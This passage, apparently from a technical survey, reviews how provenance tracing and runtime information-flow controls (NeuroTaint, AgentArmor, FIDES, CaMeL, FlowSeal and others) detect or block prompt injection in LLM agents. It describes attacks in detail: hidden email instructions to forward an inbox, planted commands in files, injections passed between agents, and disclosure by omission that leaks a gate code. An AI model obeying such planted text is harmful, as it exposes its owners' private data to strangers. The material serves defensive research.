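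Suppose the assistant reads the same note and orders new filters, using the size and shop from the owner's last order. Nothing in the order comes from the guide, so all four stages may find nothing. NeuroTaint then makes a second version of the context, replacing the source with a neutral sentence such as "No relevant information found". It gives both versions to a language model and asks whether the agent would still have placed the order. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports control influence, along with the model's stated confidence in its answer.

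This check can't find an action that the agent decided against. If the guide had convinced the assistant that the filter would last for years, it might have placed no order, and there would be no sink call for NeuroTaint to examine. Cai and colleagues' definition of control influence includes such cases, but their procedure misses them because it starts from a sink call.

It also shares leave-one-out's weakness with duplicated information, because NeuroTaint replaces one source at a time.

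### Predicting a different run

One of the paper's examples describes querying the agent again without the suspicious email, but the printed prompt instead has a judge model predict what the agent would do. The judge may be a different model from the agent, and its confidence is not a measured probability.

With a complete trace, an auditor could test the prediction by giving the agent's model the recorded context 20 times with the guide and 20 times with the neutral sentence, and counting how often it requests the order in each case. The harness wouldn't need to run the tool, so nobody would receive extra filters. If the model requested the order 19 times with the guide and twice without it, that would be strong evidence that the guide influenced the request.

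This test covers only the last decision. Without the guide, the assistant might have searched for something else earlier, and that search might have returned results the trace doesn't contain. The test also requires the original model, which the provider may have withdrawn by the time of the investigation.

### What TaintBench measured

To test NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios spread evenly over 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, information from a source should reach or influence a sink. In the other half, a source and a sink may both appear, but no information should pass between them.

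NeuroTaint detected 187 of the 200 flows, a recall of 0.935. It also raised 16 false alarms, so its precision, the share of its alerts that were correct, was 0.921. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES, a system that blocks unsafe flows at run time. The next table groups the 200 flows by the evidence needed to detect them.

| Evidence needed | Flows | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by FIDES |
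|---|---|---|---|
| Planted marker | 15 | 100% | 60% |
| Shared wording | 45 | 100% | 80% |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 88.2% | 47.1% |
| Matching fragment | 15 | 100% | 40% |
| Counterfactual check | 40 | 92.5% | 42.5% |

Thirty of the flows crossed sessions or agents. NeuroTaint found 28 of them and FIDES found five, which is good evidence that saving the graph helps. Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses overall involved text that the agent had reworded repeatedly or retrieved from memory, and the other three were cases of control influence.

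NeuroTaint's false alarms are more concentrated. It raised one in all 14 TaintBench scenarios in which the sink's content is on the same topic as the source but didn't come from it, and in only two of the other 186 scenarios without a flow.

### How far the result can be trusted

The comparison with FIDES is weaker than the scores suggest. FIDES treats a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as a reason for concern even if nothing passed along it. That is a sensible precaution in a system that blocks actions, but TaintBench counts it as a false alarm. FIDES scored below 0.667, the F1 of a program that raises an alarm in all 400 scenarios. It raised no alarms on four of the 20 frameworks, which could mean that the adaptation to those frameworks didn't work. Without those four frameworks, its F1 would be about 0.58.

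On two older benchmarks of unsafe agent behaviour, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, the two systems scored almost the same. NeuroTaint did much better only on the benchmark its developers built, where the labels match their definition of a flow. Those labels suit the question better than labels for unsafe actions do, but an independent benchmark would be more convincing. Wang and colleagues surveyed 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that tested the complete chain of provenance.

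Cai and colleagues write that "safe-control policies" use a similarity threshold of 0.95, but they don't define the term. If it refers to the scenarios without a flow, NeuroTaint had a stricter threshold in the cases where any alarm would be false. Its precision would then come partly from settings that depended on the right answer.

The team also ran each scenario five times and counted a detection if NeuroTaint raised an alarm in at least three runs. An investigator usually has only one log of the incident. If a tool detects a flow in 80% of single runs and its errors are independent, it will detect the flow in at least three of five runs 94% of the time, so the recall on a single log could be well below 0.935.

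TaintBench labels each scenario by the flow it is meant to produce, whether or not that flow occurs in a particular run. The main test used GPT-4.1 mini, which usually completed the scenarios. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547, partly because that model often stopped before the flow took place. The benchmark counts these runs as misses, so an auditor can't use its recall figure to determine what share of actual flows NeuroTaint detects.

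### Most alerts may be false

Half of TaintBench's scenarios contain a flow. In ordinary use, flows from an untrusted source to a sensitive action could be much rarer. Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs contain one, and NeuroTaint performs as it did on the benchmark, with false alarms in 16 of 200 cases, or 8%. It would then produce

0.935 × 100 ≈ 94 hits and 0.08 × 9,900 = 792 false alarms.

Only 94 of the 886 alerts, about 11%, would be correct.

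The true figure could be much better or worse, because the benchmark includes deliberately hard negatives and NeuroTaint did badly on one kind, runs that involve a similar topic but no flow. If no runs without a flow involved a similar topic, its false alarm rate would be about 1%, giving 106 false alarms, and nearly half the alerts would be correct. If 30% of those runs did, there would be about 3,000 false alarms. Such runs are ordinary, as when an assistant reads an article about filters and then writes about filters using only its owner's instructions.

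A second model can review the alerts. On TaintBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini both dismissed all 16 false alarms, but Claude Opus 4.6 kept 179 of the 187 real flows and GPT-4.1 mini kept only 126. However, the benchmark's real flows all involved attacker-controlled content, and the reviewer was instructed to treat planted test markers as sensitive. Many correctly traced flows in daily use are harmless, such as the one from the plumber's email to the calendar, and the experiment doesn't show how well a reviewer would recognise them.

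NeuroTaint's audit took 0.25 seconds on average for each unit of execution, and each query to the judge used about 457 tokens. This overhead is low enough that a team could run it over every log and reserve repeated model calls for the alerts that concern payments or private data.

### Dependencies inferred by a model

NeuroTaint uses a language model only when text matching fails. *AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses one from the start to infer the connections. For each tool call, the model reads the earlier prompts and tool results and the agent's stated reasoning, then identifies which of them led to the call. It does this separately for the choice of tool and for each argument. If a user asks an agent to remind people about a meeting, the request leads to the choice of the email tool, while an earlier tool result supplies the addresses.

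AgentArmor combines these links into a dependency graph. It also has a register of what each tool does outside the trace. For example, a command that downloads a code repository creates a folder on the computer, and a later command may read that folder even if the first command's output doesn't include its name. The register could also reveal the shared dictionary in the news example, if someone had registered it.

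AgentArmor also works as a defence because it checks the graph before each tool runs. In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it reduced the attack success rate from 28% to 4%. It detected 93% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, with false alarms in 2% of harmless cases, but it detected only 40% of attacks in the "direct" category. In one failure, the user asks the agent to read a file of notices from the landlord and follow the instructions in it. The file contains a planted command, and AgentArmor lets the agent carry it out because the user appears to have authorised whatever the file says.

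The graph may be entirely correct in that case. The action depended on the file, and the agent opened the file because the user asked it to. But the graph doesn't show how much authority the user meant to give the landlord. AgentArmor has a setting that rejects all such delegated instructions, which catches more attacks but also blocks legitimate tasks.

Inferring the graph is slow. AgentArmor took about 21 seconds in the timing test, most of it spent building the graph. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the inference can be wrong and that an attacker might exploit its mistakes.

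Using the agent's stated reasoning as evidence adds another risk, because the model generates that reasoning from the same context as its actions. Suppose the household assistant writes, "The electrician will need to get into the building," before emailing the gate code. The reason is plausible, but a hidden instruction in an email could have produced both the sentence and the action.

Stated reasoning is also often missing, because some cloud services hide it and some agents don't produce it. When it is available, an auditor can use it to choose what to test. If the reasoning lists a certain note as a basis for a decision, the auditor can remove the note and sample the decision again.

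### Creating the runs to record

A trace can't reveal a leak that nobody has triggered yet. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates requests designed to make an agent pass data between tools, then checks whether the agent sends too much. No attacker is involved. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to email the date and amount of a payment to an auditor. The agent reads the transaction record and also sends the card number and security code.

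AgentRaft compares the inputs and outputs of all the agent's tools to find pairs that could exchange data, and a language model removes pairs that make no sense. AgentRaft then joins the remaining pairs into chains that lead from a tool that reads private data to one that sends data out. For each chain, it writes five requests that should make the agent use those tools in that order. It also creates the files and contacts the agent will use, so the private values and the values the user asked to send are known in advance.

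After each run, AgentRaft calculates the over-shared data as

over-shared = (sent − (necessary ∪ intended)) ∩ retrieved.

In the payment example, the agent retrieved and sent the date, amount, card number and security code. The user intended to send only the date and amount, and the email required nothing else, so sending the card number and security code was unnecessary. Three language models vote on what was necessary, guided by privacy laws from Europe, California and China.

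The agent over-shared in 347 of 608 chains (57%) and in 38% of individual requests. If each request had an independent 38% chance of leaking, about 91% of five-request chains would contain at least one leak. The lower observed rate suggests that leaks are concentrated in certain combinations of tools, so developers could reasonably start with those.

Lin and colleagues built the four test agents using tools from a public directory and GPT-5.1 as the model. They couldn't test commercial agents because these don't expose the detailed traces that AgentRaft needs. In one of the four settings, AgentRaft found 93 of 94 leaking chains with only 150 requests. But those 94 appear to be the chains that its own larger test had identified, so the result shows that a short search can find nearly all the leaking chains that a longer one finds, though both may have missed others.

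This approach also avoids part of the attribution problem. Because AgentRaft creates the private values, it can search an outgoing email for a particular invented card number. An auditor with a customer's log, however, has to decide whether a vague sentence about someone's health came from a letter, an old note or the model's general knowledge.

### The private data in the log

A trace good enough for an audit contains nearly everything the agent read. For the household assistant, that includes the gate code, the son's allergy and every email it opened. The trace is another copy of this material, often on a different server and available to different people. OpenTelemetry warns that message fields are likely to contain personal information. The older version of its rules lists privacy as one reason developers must be able to turn off the recording of prompts and outputs.

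Removing sensitive text from the record makes some of the methods above impossible. If the harness replaces the gate code with asterisks, NeuroTaint can't match it in a later email. Storing a keyed fingerprint instead would let an auditor find exact copies of the code, but wouldn't help with a reworded diagnosis. Keeping the full text and restricting who can read it preserves more evidence, but doesn't protect the text if someone breaks into the log.

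The log also needs protection from the agent. An agent that can run shell commands under the same account as the harness may be able to edit or delete the log the harness keeps. In their survey, Wang and colleagues found that few systems reported protecting their traces from tampering. Sending each event to a separate machine where the agent has no write access would prevent later changes, although the harness could still record an event incorrectly.

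Memory makes it harder to decide how long to keep the log. If a company deletes traces after 30 days, the March conversation about the nut allergy is gone by the time the assistant orders the cake in June. Keeping each trace as long as any memory that came from it would solve this, but memories may last for years. A compromise is to delete the text and keep the graph. The auditor could then still establish that the allergy note came from the mother's conversation in March, but not whether the assistant recorded what she said correctly.

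## Can a runtime track and block these flows as they happen?

A runtime that checks every tool call can block the email before it gives the electrician the gate code, whereas a trace can only show how the code reached him afterwards. To do this, the runtime has to track where each argument came from, so it also records flows that don't appear in the agent's source code.

Several recent systems build on two designs from 2025. Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, checks labels as the agent runs. In Google DeepMind's CaMeL, a model writes the whole plan as a program before the agent reads anything.

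To compare them, suppose the household assistant's owner types, "Summarise the plumber's latest email and send it to Bob." The email contains a hidden instruction to forward her inbox to an outside address.

### FIDES checks labels at each call

FIDES gives every message, tool result and argument a label that records whether the data is trusted and lists the people who may read it. When FIDES combines two pieces of data, it applies Denning's join, so only people on both lists may read the result. The conversation also has a label, which starts out as trusted.

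1. The model asks for the plumber's latest email. The harness always allows this kind of call. The email comes back untrusted, with the owner and the plumber as its readers.
2. Adding the email to the conversation would make the conversation untrusted. FIDES stores the text in a variable instead and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model asks a second, restricted model to summarise the variable. The restricted model reads the whole email, including the hidden instruction, but has no tools. FIDES puts its summary in a new variable with the email's label.
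4. The model requests an email to Bob with the summary variable as its body. Ordinary code compares the labels with the tool's policy, and the harness sends the email only if they satisfy it.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) allow a call to a sending tool if the agent chose it in a trusted conversation, or if every recipient may already read the contents. Bob isn't permitted to read the email, but the owner named him in her request and the conversation is still trusted, so the first condition allows the call. Sending him the summary is a declassification. The hidden instruction can't trigger one because the model choosing the actions never reads that instruction.

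The model can also open a variable and read the email itself. The conversation is untrusted from then on, so FIDES would refuse to email Bob or ask the owner first. If the plumber had copied Bob in, the second alternative would still allow the email to Bob.

### CaMeL fixes the plan first

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how CaMeL works and give a short sample plan. Adapted to the owner's request, it looks like this:

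```python
email = read_latest_email("plumber")
summary = ask_restricted_model(f"Summarise: {email}")
send_email(recipient="Bob", body=summary)
```

The planning model writes this program from the owner's request, without seeing the email. An interpreter runs the program and attaches a record of sources and permitted readers to each value, and `summary` inherits both from `email`. Before the interpreter sends anything, it passes the arguments and their records to a policy function, which returns a decision and a reason. The hidden instruction reaches only the restricted model, which can't add a line to the program.

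A fixed program doesn't prevent every attack by itself. If the owner doesn't have Bob's address, the program might use the restricted model to find it in the email. An attacker could then supply a different address without changing any step of the program. CaMeL relies on the policy function to reject a recipient that came from untrusted text.

| What the email does | FIDES | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
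| Asks the agent to forward the inbox | The planning model doesn't see the request. If it opens the email, the policy blocks the forwarding. | The program has no such step. |
| Supplies a false address for Bob | The policy blocks it, unless that address may already read the email. | The policy blocks it, if it requires a trusted recipient. |
| Makes the restricted model write a false summary | Bob gets the false summary. | Bob gets the false summary. |

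A stricter policy could prevent the false summary. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models CaMeL mathematically, includes an example where the email tool accepts only a trusted subject and body. But every summary of a stranger's email derives from untrusted text, so this policy would also block accurate summaries.

### What a reviewer can now inspect

In the two-agent program discussed earlier, search results could reach the email tool even though no variable held them. CaMeL's program has one variable for the email and another for the summary, so a reviewer can trace the flow with ordinary methods. However, the model writes a new program for each request, so the program isn't in the repository and someone has to save it with the log.

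CaMeLoT can also check the program before it runs. It turns the program into a state machine and tests it against rules such as

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

AG means "in every state on every path", so whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from tainted data. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path, and the planning model can write a new program without having to undo anything, because no tool has run yet. The checker may reject some safe programs because the state machine simplifies loops.

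In FIDES, the model chooses each call after the previous one returns, so a reviewer can't read a complete plan in advance. Instead, Microsoft's released version gives the reviewer a record of the labels and policy decision for every call. For the email to Bob, that record could show a trusted recipient, an untrusted body and the decision to allow the call.

### Security and utility

The original FIDES tests, from May 2025, ran GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark. After correcting scoring errors, the researchers counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its policy checks and none against the full system. Hiding untrusted text therefore isn't enough, because the model can open a variable that holds the text and follow the instructions in it.

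The zero result also depends on unusually good labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but an operator doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
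| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

A better model helps. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with the same checks grew from 8 to 16 points.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL on newer models in October 2026. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attack cases per model. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 36.1% to 0.5% with GPT-4.1, from 24.6% to 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 1.5% to zero with Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. They warn that this may reflect the benchmark's attacks, since adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in large tests. They also switched off CaMeL's data policies, so the results measure only the benefit of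 a fixed plan.

CaMeL's restrictions lowered completion on AssetOpsBench, a separate benchmark of professional tasks, by an average of 21.6 points across the five models. The drop was smaller but still substantial for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, at 13.4 points.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), which combines a fixed plan with strict labels, lost even more task completion in exchange for security. On AgentDojo, label enforcement cut attack success to zero, but it also cut task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of the loss came from legitimate plans that used untrusted results in sensitive actions.

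### Decisions that have to depend on a stranger's text

The plumber's email affects what Bob receives, but not which tools the assistant calls. The earlier deposit example is harder, because the agent should pay only if the landlord says yes by email. The FIDES researchers classify 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks as this harder kind, but 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks.

CaMeL can cover both outcomes in the program by putting the payment inside an `if`. The restricted model reads the email and answers yes or no. An attacker who controls the email can choose between the two branches but can't add a third. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a violation of the plan.

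FIDES can do something similar by limiting the form of the restricted model's answer. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice among eight actions carries three. An operator may decide that this is too little to convey a planted instruction and let the agent act on the answer. This is a form of *endorsement*, which is the equivalent for trust of declassification. The original tests did not include this feature.

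A cap on the number of bits limits how much information passes, but not the damage it can do, since a single false "yes" could release the whole deposit. Small answers also add up, because the answers to ten yes-or-no questions about a private letter can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities.

FIDES's formal guarantee is explicit secrecy, a property that rules out forbidden copying of data. It doesn't cover control influence, so an observer could still infer information from the agent's choice of calls. The researchers considered full noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially bar the agent from any publicly visible action after reading something private.

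Some tasks can't be planned in advance because each step only becomes clear after the previous one. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) cites a result from the AgentDyn benchmark in which CaMeL completed 0% of these open-ended tasks.

Untrusted text can also bias a judgement without giving any instruction. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, define the missing protection as

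J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d).

Here J is the agent's decision, q is the user's request, d is the material the agent has to read and δ is an addition to that material that shouldn't change the decision. For example, if a seller adds "experts consider this the best product available" to a page, a shopping agent should rank the product as before. CaMeL can't ensure this, because the agent can produce a biased ranking without making a forbidden tool call. Both CaMeL and FIDES also assume that the tools are trustworthy.

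### Labels that spread and labels that disappear

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in multi-agent systems without using a language model. Each agent kept the most sensitive label it had encountered. In tasks with 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, the share of calls with a sensitive label was about five percentage points higher when messages went through a central agent than when the agents that needed to communicate were linked directly.

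Labels spread less when only a few agents had the sensitive tools. They also spread less when there were more agents, but adding agents creates more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190. No layout stopped the labels from spreading, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification.

RTBAS, a 2025 system that Kolluri and colleagues summarise, reduces label creep at the model call. It uses attention or a second model to estimate which inputs influenced the output, and passes on only those inputs' labels. Sightline, which removed half the label creep in its agent test, could also make this estimate, but either method can drop a label that should have been kept.

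Labels can also disappear when one agent calls another. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent put the summary into a sentence asking a notification agent to send it, and the notification agent's planner treated that sentence as its user's request. The planner's program sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to an outside address. All three agents were running CaMeL, and each followed its own plan correctly.

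The proposed repair, multi-CaMeL, separates the request from the data. The receiving planner gets a message such as "send the provided content to the recipient", and its program fetches the content from a variable. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. Multi-CaMeL stopped the few attacks that had still succeeded and lowered completion on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average.

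A label also has to last beyond the current request. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that saves an invoice containing an attacker's account number on Monday. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay the invoice. SPA shows Tuesday's planner only a description of the saved invoice and restores the original label when the program fetches the account number. The memory firewall and MemLineage, discussed earlier, also keep labels with stored text. In tests with several linked requests, SPA's label checks held attack success to 0.2% but reduced completion from 62.5% to 35.3%.

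### Writing the policies and answering the prompts

Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports. A public report contains an instruction to read a file of secrets and post its contents as a comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but the runtime then marks the conversation as private. Because the comment tool accepts only public material, the runtime blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it.

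That protection depends on the developer labelling the file tool. In the released version, a tool without a label counts as trusted and public, so a forgotten label leaves a gap without any warning. *APPA* (2026) treats missing labels more cautiously, so any call it allows with partial labels would also be allowed with complete ones.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental versions of the technique for GitHub's command-line coding agent and its MCP server. The server labels material from public repositories "public" and "untrusted", and material from private ones "private" and "trusted". This is simple, but if an employee pastes a stranger's bug report into a private repository, the server will wrongly label it "trusted".

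Tools from other companies require more work from the developer, who has to define the format of each tool's results, write a function that passes labels through the tool, and choose or write a policy for it. Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's guarantees likewise depend on each tool's policy being correct and complete.

A good policy can make declassification easier to understand. One of Microsoft's example policies governs messages to a Teams channel. If the conversation is untrusted, the policy checks whether every channel member is allowed to read the message. If any are not, the user gets a prompt that identifies who would gain access. *SafeFlow* (2026) sets a useful limit on the role of models in such decisions by letting them point to evidence but not authorise the release.

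Labels can reduce how often an agent has to ask for approval. Kolluri and colleagues compared agents on AgentDojo using o3-mini. An ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals over all the tasks it completed. Adding labels reduced this to 32, and FIDES reduced it to 19. Their system, Prudentia, gives the model information about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19 approvals and completed 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES needed 37 and completed 75.7%.

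Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse it once instead of approving ten separate actions. But if an attacker has hidden an eleventh task in the email and the user misses it, the endorsement covers that task too.

These tests show how many prompts users would get, but not how well users would answer them, because no people took part. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones, though they acknowledge that frequent prompts lead people to approve without reading.

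Sequeira and Iqbal's Agent-Sentry learns from an agent's past runs instead of using handwritten policies. A classifier checks the sequence of calls and the source of each argument. If the result is inconclusive, a second check allows familiar values from trusted sources, and a model evaluates the remaining cases. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful attacks and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs.

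Such a system is easier to add to an existing agent, but some attacks will get through. It also relies on the agent to report where each argument came from, and an instruction that misleads the agent might make it report a false source. FIDES and CaMeL use ordinary code to record where arguments came from.

### Disclosure by omission

Suppose a stranger shares a page listing eight possible gate codes and asks the household assistant to delete the outdated ones. The assistant deletes seven and leaves 4471, which reveals the code to the stranger even though the assistant wrote nothing private. The list has to include the right answer, so the method works best for facts with few plausible values, such as a diagnosis.

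Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested this attack, disclosure by omission, on agents that held people's private records. One defence was a detailed prompt instructing the agent to get the owner's consent when someone requested information. With this prompt, the agent leaked at most 3.0% of the private items under older attacks but 75.6% under disclosure by omission, because it treated the request as a clean-up job and never began the consent procedure.

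A conservative label would catch the deletions, but it would also block a message about the weather to the same stranger. Shim and colleagues' defence, FlowSeal, uses a model to tell such cases apart.

FlowSeal's code intercepts every call that writes or shares something, regardless of the agent's reasoning. If the recipient is unknown and the agent has read protected records, the code sends those records and the proposed output to a separate model, which returns only "safe" or "blocked". This model doesn't receive the conversation, so an attacker has much less opportunity to manipulate its output.

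Across eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal leaked 0–3.3% of private items, with a rate of 2.3% under disclosure by omission. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of five prompt-based defences, which leaked 54.7% of private items under disclosure by omission. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, FlowSeal reduced leakage by omission from 34.7% to zero.

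The paper includes a proof that protected records can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly answers "safe". The code guarantees that the check happens, but the verdict still comes from a model. Shim and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of FlowSeal and tested it against an attacker who asks the agent to fill in a shared document:

| Version of FlowSeal | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
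|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No privacy guidance in the agent's prompt | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| No interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checker always blocks | 1.3% | 0% |
| Checker always allows | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The checker is therefore essential to both security and usefulness. The second row is harder to reconcile with the design, because Shim and colleagues describe the prompt as unnecessary for security, yet leakage rose from 0.5% to 8.8% without it.

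Ordinary code makes FIDES's policy decisions, so the FlowSeal paper is wrong to criticise FIDES for leaving enforcement to the language model. The two systems differ more in how they relax a label. FIDES applies fixed rules about trust and readers, while FlowSeal uses a model to judge whether the content reveals protected information.

FlowSeal's 72.4% comes from tasks that needed no private information. When someone had a legitimate reason to receive a record and the owner was willing to consent, the agent shared it only 32.7% of the time under FlowSeal, compared with 61–86% under the other defences tested. The agent often failed to ask the owner for consent.
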